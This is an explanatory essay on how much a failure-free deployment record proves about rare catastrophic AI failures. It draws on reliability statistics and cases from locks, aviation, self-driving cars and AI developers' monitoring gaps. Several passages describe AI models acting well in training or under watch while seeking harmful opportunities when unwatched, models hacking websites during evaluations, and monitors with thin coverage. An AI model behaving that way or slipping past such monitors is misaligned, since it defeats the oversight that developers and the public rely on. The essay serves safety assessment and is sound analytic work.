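# What an incident-free deployment record shows about AI failures that someone searches for

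## What a clean record is and what it is used to claim

A clean record is a period of deployment in which nobody observed a catastrophic failure. Operators of aircraft, power stations and telephone exchanges have long cited such records as evidence of safety, and developers of AI models now do the same. For example, when hundreds of millions of people use a chatbot for months and no disaster follows, the developer or an outside reviewer counts this in the model's favour.

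A year without incidents is good evidence for some conclusions and almost none for others, depending mostly on whether anyone was trying to make the system fail. Such records can affect risk assessments. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed a risk report on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 and wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been publicly deployed for weeks without major incidents.

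### A lock that no burglar has tried

Suppose a housing company fits the same make of lock to 3,000 front doors. Residents unlock each door about four times a day, and in ten years no door opens for anyone without its key. The locks then have a clean record over about 44 million openings.

A *failure* is an output or action of the system that causes, or would cause, the harm in question. For a lock, the harm is entry by someone with no right to enter, so the lock fails when it opens without its key. A key that snaps in the frost is a nuisance but doesn't count as a failure. Anyone relying on the record has to decide what counts before counting anything. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989), an early guide to measuring software reliability with statistics, puts a definition of significant failures first among the things a tester needs. For AI, the Alignment Research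 Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses "catastrophic" only for behaviour that must never occur in the real world, which includes destroying all life on Earth but not a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian.

A *trigger* is an input or situation that makes the system fail. Suppose this lock's bolt slides back when someone pushes in a blank key of the right width, lifts the handle hard and turns the key. Every lock has had this defect since it left the factory. Musa and Ackerman call such a defect a fault and distinguish it from a failure, which happens only when someone runs the software on an input that exposes the fault. The housing company's record is a count of failures, which is zero even though each of the 3,000 locks has the fault.

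*Exposure* is the amount of use behind a record, here the 44 million openings. A report of "no failures" means little without it because, as Musa and Ackerman put it, "A piece of software that is never executed never fails." They measured exposure in processor time. For an AI model the unit might be conversations, hours of work or attack campaigns. The choice matters because a count of conversations can give a two-line question about a recipe the same weight as a ten-hour stretch of unsupervised programming.

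*Ordinary use* is use by people who are not trying to make the system fail. Residents usually put in the right key and turn it, but occasionally somebody comes home drunk and tries the neighbour's door, or a child pokes a coin into the slot. A system's *operational profile* is the probability distribution of the inputs it meets in a given kind of use. For the locks, it is a list of everything that happens to them and how often. In this building, the blank key with the lifted handle has a frequency of practically zero, which is why ten years passed without an incident. The millions of successes don't rule out the trigger, even if some of them came very close to it. Musa and Ackerman point out that an input the software handles correctly may differ from one it doesn't by a single bit among thousands.

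*Targeted search* means choosing inputs or actions to find a trigger, usually by learning from earlier tries. Suppose a burglar buys the same lock, clamps it in a vice and works on it for a weekend. The burglar doesn't care how residents normally use the lock, so he sets aside the right key and tries a blank. He notices that the bolt gives a little when the handle moves, and lifts harder on the next try. After a few hundred tries, he has found a way to open the lock without its key, which the residents' 44 million openings over ten years never revealed.

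A clean record can only show that nobody observed a failure, which is a weaker claim than that no failure happened. Hotel locks are an example. Saflok keycard locks, a 36-year-old line according to Dark Reading's *Millions of Hotel Rooms Worldwide Vulnerable to Door Lock Exploit*, are on more than three million doors in 131 countries. Guests had presumably used them billions of times before a team of seven researchers found, in the late summer of 2022, a series of flaws that let a person with a customised keycard open the doors, even when deadbolted. Dormakaba, the maker, knew of no past use of the technique, according to RFID Journal's *Hackers Show Vulnerabilities of RFID-Based Hotel Door Locks*, but the researchers replied that somebody could have used it in secret, and thought it unlikely that they were the first to find it.

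### One billion conversations

The same terms apply to an AI model. Suppose a developer releases a model, and people hold one billion conversations with it over one year. Nobody observes a catastrophic failure, meaning something like usable help with a weapon that could kill thousands, or an action by the model itself that does harm on that scale.

The exposure is one billion conversations. Ordinary use includes homework, cover letters, code, medical worries and arguments about films. The operational profile covers everything people type, upload or let the model do, and nobody can write it down in full. A trigger might be an odd phrasing, a very long document with a strange passage in the middle, or a combination of tools and permissions that no tester set up.

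A billion conversations is a modest figure by current standards. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Even at ten messages per conversation, ChatGPT would have passed a billion conversations in four days. OpenAI has since reported that its models reach more than one billion active users in *Building abundant intelligence*, an announcement that CTV News covered in the summer of 2026.

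The bare description omits what share of the billion came from people trying to break the model, whether the developer swapped in a new version in June, and how anyone would have noticed a failure in a conversation that only the user read. Two models could therefore fit the description and deserve very different amounts of trust.

### How a hidden trigger comes to light

The model could have a trigger that a year of use has not brought out. The Alignment Research Center, a group that works on the theory of AI safety, has a list that covers most of the ways the trigger could still come out. The group wrote the list for a slightly different purpose, to describe how a model can still fail after adversarial training. In that training, a team of testers hunts for inputs that make the model behave catastrophically, and the developer then trains the model until those inputs no longer do so.

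Ordinary users may find a trigger by accident, because they try inputs that the testers never considered. A clean record bears most directly on this way of finding triggers. A billion conversations contain many requests far stranger than a small team would think up, and if none of them ended badly, that counts in the model's favor. The chance that users find a trigger by accident depends on how much they use the model and how often ordinary use comes near the trigger.

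People may also look for a trigger on purpose, and with more resources than the testers had. The Alignment Research Center adds that users often jailbreak AI systems shortly after release, despite the developer's efforts. (A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to refuse.) The chance that someone finds a trigger this way depends on how many people are searching, how skilled they are, and how much they learn from each attempt, and hardly at all on how often the trigger comes up in everyday conversation.

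The last item on the list is that an intelligent system may purposely avoid acting catastrophically when it suspects that it is in training. This is a reason testers might miss a failure, but it also suggests a third route to add to the other two, in which the model itself finds the trigger. A model that holds back in training must have some way of telling training from deployment. The Alignment Research Center describes an engineering assistant that suggests nothing dangerous in training and then seeks out opportunities when the harm would be real. The trigger in that case is more a situation than a sentence, such as an unwatched server or a permission that someone forgot to withdraw. A model with no hidden aims could also find such a trigger if, while working on a hard task, it kept trying ways round an obstacle until one of them worked and did great damage.

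A clean deployment record is weak evidence about whether an AI system would ever cause harm deliberately. The system is comparable to a night porter who has keys to most of a building and has behaved perfectly for ten years. Unlike a lock, a porter has motives, so residents who wonder whether the porter will ever rob them don't learn much by counting how many times the doors have opened properly.

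### Four claims

People who cite a clean record usually cite it for one of four claims, and often slide from one to another without noticing.

1. Failures are rare in the same kind of use.
2. Failures will stay rare when use grows.
3. People who search for a failure will not find one.
4. The model will not seek one out.

Claim 1, about the same kind of use, is closest to what the developer saw. Supporting it requires a count of the exposure, some assurance that someone would have noticed a failure, and grounds for thinking that next year's model and users will resemble this year's. Musa and Ackerman's simplest model, in which expected failures are proportional to use, holds only while both the software and its operational profile stay the same. They also advised suppliers to build usage meters into their products and to encourage customers to report every failure, even minor ones, because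 a supplier who knows neither how much people use the product nor how often it fails cannot compute anything. The housing company meets these requirements reasonably well. It knows roughly how often its doors open, and most residents would notice a burglary.

Growth in use also creates a difficulty, even if people go on using the model exactly as before. The Alignment Research Center points out that a model spends far more time deployed than in training, so a constant chance of catastrophe can be small enough to stay hidden throughout training and still large enough to make a catastrophe likely eventually. The same reasoning applies when a model goes from its first year of deployment to a much busier tenth. Use also rarely grows without changing. If a lock company wins contracts for hospitals and seaside hotels, its locks will be exposed to salt air, trolleys and confused patients. Claim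 2 therefore needs evidence about how the failure rate behaves in the far tail, where no one has yet seen a failure, and about who the new users will be.

The residents' 44 million openings are almost no evidence for claim 3, which is about people who search. It would help to have a record of who tried to open the lock, with what tools, for how long, and how far they got. Musa and Ackerman drew a similar distinction within software testing, where they put the discovery of inputs that make a program fail outside the domain of reliability measurement. Claim 1 can be true when claim 3 is false, as with the blank-key lock, which is extremely reliable for residents but useless against anyone who knows the trick. The reverse is also possible, if searchers who are all after weapons recipes never notice that a model gives dangerously wrong doses for some uncommon drug.

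A public model attracts people who try to break it, so a real record mixes ordinary use with these attempts. Some of the billion conversations may be strong evidence for claim 3, but the developer has to identify them rather than cite the total.

Claim 4, that the model will not seek out a failure, is the hardest to support by observation, because the model may behave differently when it is watched. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky describes two versions of this problem. He names the first after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who looked unusually clean while others were caught doping, but had hidden his own doping unusually well. Good behaviour and well-concealed bad behaviour look the same from outside. He names the second after King Lear, whose daughters were loving until he handed over his kingdom. A model may behave well consistently while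 people hold power, but that doesn't show what it would do with a real chance to take that power away. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* still uses deployment history as evidence, arguing partly from the lack of warning signs in earlier, similar models, though it grants that a model unwilling to risk getting caught could look harmless for months.

Evidence for claim 4 has to come from something other than a longer run of the same observations. Karnofsky suggests studying models' internal workings and supervising models well enough to catch deception reliably. He also cites Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, so the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide on the road. He guesses that regulators caught the company by testing cars under road conditions and working out how the device operated. Regulators can test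 a car on the road, but nobody should give a model a real opportunity to disempower people to see whether it takes it.

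## How to calculate what failure-free ordinary use shows

Of the four claims, only claim 1, that failures are rare in the same kind of use, follows from a clean record by arithmetic. The arithmetic assumes that every conversation has the same probability p of ending in a catastrophic failure, and that the outcome of one conversation doesn't affect any other. Neither assumption is quite true of a chatbot, but they simplify the calculation and usually make the record look like stronger evidence than it is. A claim that the record doesn't support even under these assumptions is therefore probably unsupported without them.

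### The rule of three

A conversation that fails with probability p goes well with probability 1 − p, so n conversations all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a tiny p and a large n, this is almost exactly e⁻ⁿᵖ, where np is the expected number of failures. A model that fails catastrophically once in a billion conversations on average has a 37% chance of getting through a year of one billion conversations without a catastrophic failure. A model that fails ten times as often would have a year without one about once in 22,000 years.

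Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Solving e⁻ⁿᵖ = 0.05 gives np ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/n. Under this *rule of three*, n trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 3/n. For the billion conversations, the bound is 3×10⁻⁹, or about one failure in 330 million conversations. For the housing company's 44 million door openings, it is about one in 15 million. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

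A classical 95% confidence bound on the failure rate means that if the rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains the difference. To get a probability for the rate itself, an assessor also has to say how likely the various rates seemed before seeing the record.

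The bound looks less impressive as a number of failures than as a rate. At 3×10⁻⁹ per conversation, another billion conversations would include three catastrophes on average. This number is the same for a record of any size, because 3/n × n is always 3. A developer with a hundred times the traffic gets a per-conversation bound a hundred times lower, but still can't exclude an average of three catastrophes in another year with the same traffic.

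### The next billion conversations

People who cite a clean record mostly care about how likely future failures are. To calculate that, an assessor needs a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes beliefs about p before seeing the evidence. The simplest is a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

Under a uniform prior, the chance of n clean conversations is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all values of p, which comes to 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + m clean conversations is 1/(n + m + 1) by the same calculation. Dividing the second expression by the first gives the chance that the next m conversations go well, given that n already have:

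(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this probability is almost exactly one half. After a year of a billion failure-free conversations, the odds of a second failure-free year at the same level of use are therefore even. We could have 95% confidence of no failure only for the next 53 million conversations, or about 19 days.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published a version of this result, with exposure measured in hours of operation, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If a system has run for t hours without failing, and the assessor brings no useful prior beliefs, it has about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. Their example was commercial aviation. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes an email in which Strigini recalled that, for a claim of 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour, the limited flying done before certification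 added almost nothing to the confidence people already had.

The uniform prior is a strange description of anyone's beliefs about a product on sale. It gives only a one-in-a-million chance that p is below one in a million, and a developer who believed that would never release the model. The Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative that puts more weight on values near 0 and 1, raises the chance of a clean second year from 50% to 71%. The choice of prior would matter little if there were many failures to count, but with none, as Zhao and colleagues warn, the conclusion is very sensitive to it. The 50% figure is therefore roughly what the record supports when an assessor has no other good reason to trust the system.

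### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation engineers met this problem decades ago because their targets were so strict. American and European rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the life of an aircraft type. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives this requirement as a probability of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour.

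In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated what it would take to show such a figure by testing, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system had a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testers running one copy would need about 10¹⁰ hours on average, or more than a million years, to see a single failure. Ten copies running in parallel would need 10⁹ hours each, or about 114,000 years. Even 10,000 copies would need 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten. These times are for a test that stops at the first failure, which is the shortest possible test but a very unreliable one.

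With redundancy, testers could establish a very low failure rate without impractically long tests, provided the redundant versions fail independently. Suppose three teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output, so that it fails only if at least two versions go wrong on the same input. Each version fails once in a million runs, a rate that testers can measure. Under the independence assumption, at least two versions will fail together about three times in 10¹² runs. A system that runs once a second would then have roughly a 10⁻⁸ chance of failing in any hour.

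All of this depends on the versions failing independently. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything up to about 1 in 100. They cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. Testers also can't confirm independence at the level they need without doing the test they hoped to avoid. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would most likely turn up no joint failure. The testers might then conclude that the versions are independent and estimate a failure rate for the system over 300 times lower than the real one.

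An AI developer can make the same mistake by multiplying a model's failure rate by that of the filter that screens its answers. If the model gives dangerous help in one of 10,000 harmful requests, and the filter misses one dangerous answer in 1,000, multiplying gives one in ten million. The true rate could be higher, because an odd phrasing that confuses the model may well confuse the filter too. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini make a similar point about self-driving cars, many of which carry a separate safety monitor that can brake in an emergency. How well the monitor works depends on the car it is monitoring, so nobody can measure the two separately and combine the results.

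Butler and Finelli also considered *reliability-growth models*, which extrapolate from a history of repairs. Testers run a program until it fails, remove the bug, run it again, and plot how the failure rate falls. One program from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. When Butler and Finelli extended this trend to the level that a flight control system needs, they found that testers would have to remove 23 bugs. Each bug would take longer to turn up than the one before, and the last alone would take about 340,000 years. No experiment had confirmed that the trend holds anywhere near such low failure rates. A developer who retrains a model after every bad answer faces the same difficulty, because the remaining failures are the ones that take longest to appear.

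### Miles without a death

Self-driving cars have an easier target than aircraft because they are measured against human drivers, who crash fairly often. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The calculation uses the formula behind the rule of three. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

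This is the best case, in which nobody dies. If the cars kill people at about the same rate as human drivers, a regulator who wants to measure that rate to within 20% needs them to drive 8.8 billion miles. That would take the same hundred cars 400 years, and they would kill about 96 people. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't show that a car is safe enough before it goes on sale, and that is still the view in the engineering literature. *CUBICS* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate the safety of machine-learning components, calls demonstrations by mileage impractical for rare catastrophic events.

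Jones, a software engineering researcher, called the 400-year figure "just silly" and asked why anyone would assume only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years and the 275 million miles in under six months.

Jones's arithmetic is correct, and the objection applies even more strongly to AI models, which accumulate exposure far faster than any fleet of cars. However, a test with 100,000 cars on public roads no longer takes place before release, so customers and everyone near them bear the risk that the test was supposed to measure.

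Scale also helps less when the target isn't a fixed rate per mile. For a catastrophe that could kill thousands, people are more likely to care whether it happens at all than how often it happens per conversation. Suppose the public would accept one such event per century from a given model. A developer with a billion conversations a year then needs p to be below 10⁻¹¹, and by the rule of three would need 300 billion clean conversations to show it, which would take 300 years. A developer with a hundred times the traffic would also need 300 years, because it collects conversations a hundred times faster but needs each to be a hundred times safer.

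### The worst prior that fits

Besides incident counts, evidence about a car or an AI model comes from design reviews, simulations, laboratory tests and experience with earlier versions. This evidence should count too, and a Bayesian calculation can include it through the prior. But a prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and no assessor has evidence that detailed. Assessors often fill the gaps with a convenient curve, which may be more optimistic than they intended.

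In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) developed an alternative that later papers call *conservative Bayesian inference*. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend. From all the priors that fit those beliefs, they then use the one that is worst for the claim they want to make.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to self-driving cars. The assessor starts with an engineering goal, ε, the failure rate the designers were aiming for, and states a confidence θ that they reached it. This confidence has to come from evidence gathered before road testing, such as how often similar designs with similar checks turned out to be sound. The only other input to the prior is a floor on the failure rate, which is needed because even perfect software can't prevent every burst tyre.

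The assessor next states the claim, for example that the death rate per mile is below some bound b. Infinitely many priors fit the assessor's beliefs, and Zhao and colleagues prove which is the worst. For a failure-free record, the worst prior puts probability θ on ε, the highest rate that still meets the goal, and the remaining 1 − θ on a rate just above b. Of all the cars too dangerous to pass, one with a rate just above b is the most likely to finish the test without a death, so putting all the doubt there makes the clean record as uninformative as possible.

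Bayes' theorem then weighs each spike by how well it predicts n clean miles. The assessor's confidence in the claim becomes:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

In their worked example, a company aims for cars a hundred times safer than human drivers, so ε is 1.09×10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile. It wants to claim only that the cars are as safe as human drivers, so b is 1.09×10⁻⁸. Suppose the assessor starts out 90% confident that the company met its goal, and the cars then drive 69 million miles without a death. Cars that met the goal would do this more than 99% of the time, and cars just above the human rate about 47% of the time. Multiplying by the starting weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives about 0.893 and 0.047. Since 0.893 is 95% of the total, the assessor can be 95% confident in the claim after a quarter of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock required.

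An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence that the goal is met needs 476 million miles to reach the same point, well above the classical figure.

The same is true of the billion conversations. Suppose the developer's goal was a failure rate of 10⁻¹¹ per conversation. If an assessor is 90% confident before release that the model meets this goal, a year without failures supports a bound of about one failure in 1.3 billion conversations, with 95% confidence. If the assessor is only 10% confident, the bound is about one in 190 million. The rule of three gives a bound between the two, one in 330 million. Two assessors could therefore correctly calculate bounds that differ by a factor of about seven from the same record.

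With these beliefs, no amount of failure-free driving can support a bound tighter than ε. Zhao and colleagues consider this limit a strength, because the assessor gave no reason to believe the failure rate is lower than the goal.

Small doubts greatly affect such calculations. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a regulator who is 99% sure that a new system fails at most once in a billion uses. The regulator allows a 1% chance that the safety argument contains a mistake, and in that case trusts only that the system fails at most once in a thousand uses. The worst-case chance of an accident on the next use is then about 0.01 × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁵. That is ten thousand times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance of a mistake. Improving the claimed rate to one in a trillion would hardly change the result.

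Failure-free use reduces this kind of doubt quickly at first. In another of their examples, an assessor is 80% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses. If the remaining 20% could hide a system that fails every time, the starting bound is about one in five. After 1,000 uses without an accident, it falls to one in 10,000, because a grossly unsafe system would almost certainly have failed by then. The bound then falls more slowly, approaching one in 100,000 without ever reaching it. For an AI model, the first weeks of use can rule out a very bad model, but it takes years to tell a rare failure from an extremely rare one.

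### Confidence for the next stage

The best case for relying on a clean record uses it to justify only a short period of further use. A regulator deciding whether a pilot scheme may continue for another year needs to know only that an accident in that year is unlikely, not the failure rate over the system's whole life. If the year passes without an accident, the regulator will have more evidence for the next decision. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini call this *confidence bootstrapping*.

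Their simplest version starts with the probability that the system has no dangerous fault at all, so that p is exactly zero. An assessor may be able to defend a substantial probability for a simple, well-checked machine, such as an automated crane in a closed factory. The assessor doesn't estimate how often the system would fail if it does have a fault, and the calculation again assumes the worst. The worst case is a failure rate low enough for the system to have survived so far but high enough to cause trouble soon. A system with a very high failure rate would already have failed, and one with a very low rate would pose little danger in the next stage.

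The result depends only on the ratio of future use to past use. Bishop and colleagues define the *confidence horizon* as the amount of further operation for which the required confidence holds. If the regulator wants 95% confidence of no accident, the horizon grows with the starting belief like this:

| Starting probability that the system has no dangerous fault | Further use covered, as a multiple of past use |
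|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 72% | 0.5 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 92% | 5 |
| 95% | 100 |

Under the uniform prior, a year without failures gave 95% confidence of no failures for only the next 19 days. With an 82% starting belief, it gives that confidence for the whole following year, and with 92%, for five years if the amount of use stays constant. The record adds almost nothing in the bottom row, because an assessor who starts at 95% already has the confidence the regulator asked for.

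Bishop and colleagues also show how a fleet could grow on this basis. Suppose the regulator accepts a 10% risk of an accident in each stage, and the assessor starts with 80% confidence that the cars are safe enough for their remaining faults not to matter during the trial. An accident-free record then covers three times as much future use. One car drives for the first month. As long as there are no accidents, the operator may run three cars in the second month and nine in the third. After those three months, the fleet has driven 13 vehicle-months, which covers another 39, or a little over four months for the nine cars. If there is an 80% chance that the cars never cause an accident, the total risk can't exceed 20%, however many stages there are.

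The faster a fleet grows, the sooner it reaches the horizon. If the horizon is five times past use, one clean year covers a fleet of fixed size for five more years. If the operator instead adds cars at a steady rate throughout, that year covers only about one year and five months more, because many more cars are in use in the later months.

The approach is still in use, and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes it as a way to contain risk early while evidence accumulates. AI developers can reasonably use it to argue for staged releases, in which a model goes to a thousand users before a million. It also gives some support to METR's use of a few incident-free weeks as evidence about Claude Opus 4.6, provided the conclusion covers only a limited period of similar use.

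The strength of the conclusion depends largely on whether an assessor can defend the starting belief. Bishop and colleagues don't think a substantial probability of zero faults is generally plausible for control systems that rely heavily on machine learning. They suggest starting from a belief that p is too small to matter over the period in question, which is easier to defend but covers only a short stretch of use. For a language model, the most convincing reason for a high starting belief would probably be that the model isn't capable of the failure. If tests before release show that a model doesn't know enough to give usable help with a weapon that could kill thousands, no conversation should get such help out of it. This reason disappears as models become more capable, and a long failure-free record from weaker models can't replace it.

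A single accident also invalidates the argument. Bishop and colleagues accept this for the early stages, when an accident after so little use would be alarming anyway. Even without an accident, the people in the first stage take the risk when there is the least evidence of safety. The calculation can limit that risk, but it can't determine whether they would agree to it.

### When the record is enough

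A clean record justifies confidence when the claim is modest compared with the amount of use. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, an email discussion of the RAND report, Bishop (2016) suggested looking at crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and air bags would still keep many crashes from being fatal. Crashes are common enough that about a million crash-free miles would show, with 95% confidence, that a driverless car crashes no more often than a human driver. A hundred cars could cover that distance in a year by driving 10,000 miles each.

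The billion conversations can strongly support claims of this kind. Suppose a developer wants to show that its model deletes a user's files without permission in fewer than one in ten million conversations. At that rate, the developer would expect 100 cases in a billion conversations. If none actually occurred, the claim is practically certain under the simple model. But the same billion conversations provide almost no support for a claim of fewer than one in a trillion, because a model with a rate a hundred times higher than that would still have no cases 90% of the time.

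Another favourable case is a system that testers can run more times than it will ever be used. Butler and Finelli found that about 1.3 years of testing could show that a system meets their aviation-grade target if it receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test. An emergency shutdown system that acts only a few times in its life is well suited to this kind of testing. A chatbot is close to the opposite, since its users send more requests in a day than most test teams send in a year.

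The record must also come from the same system. If the developer replaced the model in June, only the conversations since June count directly, and half a billion of them give a bound of 6×10⁻⁹ instead of 3×10⁻⁹. The older conversations can help only if the developer has separate evidence that the new version is at least as safe. The kind of use must also stay the same. Thomas (2016) replied to Bishop that the million-mile figure holds only if the driverless cars meet the same range of conditions as human drivers, and equally often.

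Finally, the formula assumes that the conversations are independent. If a million students paste in the same homework question, the developer learns much less than from a million different questions. Suppose the billion conversations came in groups of 100 so similar that either every conversation in a group would fail or none would. The record would then contain only ten million independent trials, and the bound would rise from 3×10⁻⁹ to 3×10⁻⁷.

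Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied the case where an assessor only suspects such a link. In some of their scenarios, a failure-free record gives less confidence than a record with a few failures. If failures might come in clusters, a long run of successes could be a quiet spell in an unreliable system, whereas a few isolated failures would suggest that there are no clusters. They also found that testing doesn't help an assessor who starts with too little confidence in the system, because even good results will eventually lower that confidence.

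## How to check that failures would have been seen and that conditions are the same

The 3/n bound counts every unnoticed failure as a success and applies only to the same system in the same kind of use. Before quoting it, an assessor has to estimate how many failures would have gone unseen and how much of the record comes from conditions like those expected in future use.

### How missed failures weaken the bound

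Suppose somebody notices each catastrophic failure with probability d. A model with failure probability p then produces about d·n·p noticed failures in n conversations, so a record with no noticed failures puts an upper bound of 3/(d·n) on p. If d is 0.1, a billion conversations give a bound of 3×10⁻⁸, or about one failure in 33 million conversations. At that rate, the year would have contained 30 catastrophic failures, with a 5% chance that nobody noticed any.

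In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) are stricter and require perfect failure detection before anyone applies the formula. They also warn that one failure can mask another. For example, a chatbot's safeguards might fail and let it agree to help with a nerve agent, but it might then get the chemistry wrong. Nobody would be hurt, and the user would have no reason to complain to the developer.

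A developer can't estimate d from a clean record, because the record contains no failures to count. It can instead plant known failures and count how many its monitors catch. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi (2026), summarises Anthropic's test results for the monitors that check its staff's use of AI agents. A second-stage filter cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the true alarms.

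Coverage also limits d. Anthropic's monitors cover only 0.2% of some kinds of internal traffic. If a developer read 0.2% of a billion conversations and had no other way to learn of a failure, d would be at most about 0.002, and the bound would be no better than one failure in 670,000 conversations.

This assumes that the developer picks the 0.2% at random. In general, d is the share of failures that somebody notices, which can be very different from the share of conversations that somebody watches. If monitors cover 90% of conversations but nearly all the failures occur in the other 10%, d is close to zero.

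### Why failures of AI models go unnoticed

A user who gets dangerous help from a chatbot may be the only person who reads the response. Any harm happens somewhere else, perhaps much later, and investigators may never connect it to a conversation. Suppose harm always comes to light six months after the conversation that caused it. Even if investigators always traced it correctly, a one-year record would cover only the first six months of conversations, and a model released five months ago would have no record.

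People would certainly notice an attack that killed thousands. They would be much less likely to notice usable instructions that the recipient never acted on, although these also count as a failure. A developer may therefore be able to claim a high d for completed disasters but only a low d for failures.

Sometimes the evidence exists but nobody has read it. In 2026 Anthropic's models hacked real websites in three incidents during evaluations. Zvi points out that Anthropic didn't notice until events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old transcripts. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives asks Anthropic which models and dates the 141,006 reviewed runs cover, and whether it can now affirm that there were no other incidents. A developer that stores its logs can at least raise d after the fact by reviewing them.

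Outsiders who find a failure may also have nowhere to report it. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. To report jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, researchers must first be accepted to a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits plays a part, because a written record of a flaw could later help plaintiffs prove negligence.

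Some failures therefore never reach the developer, and others are reported only to the developer. The same record can have a high d for the developer, who sees the confidential reports, and a low d for a customer or regulator who doesn't.

One exception is Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks that get its model Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks, which accepts reports from anyone and doesn't require a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to collect reports about every developer's models and publish how many jailbreaks people find, how severe they are and how long the fixes take. FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026, is a first step. It sends reports to CERT/CC, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988.

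### 133 million chats without a filter

Anthropic runs classifiers that screen conversations and block help with biological weapons. From May 2025, when it first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026, the classifiers didn't run on any traffic from the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors had no screening that could have stopped a malicious applicant.

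The cause was a flag meant only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging. No suspicious exchange reached a reviewer, so for eleven months d was close to zero on these platforms unless a contractor chose to report a problem. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, published while the gap was still open, didn't cover the platforms. The company disclosed the gap in its next risk report, on 14 August, and changed its assessment of the February risk from very low to low.

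Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts to find out what had happened. Its model Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the human users had typed and flagged 1,197 transcripts for harmful biological content. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, in which people try to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix it. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

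This is fairly good evidence that few contractors, if any, openly asked for help with a weapon. It is weaker evidence about disguised requests, because the scan looked for harmful content in what people typed. The hundreds of red-teaming transcripts it flagged show that it could recognise some dangerous requests, but estimating d would also require counting the ones it missed.

The red-teaming transcripts also deserve more suspicion than the others. Anthropic concedes that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That person's requests would have looked like part of the job. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 that were flagged, then by the rule of three, up to about one in ten of the 378, or about 38, could still involve misuse.

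The lack of known harm also doesn't show that the filters were unnecessary. Most of the conversations were short, and the contractors were doing paid work, so they used the system very differently from someone who wants a weapon and has months to spend on it.

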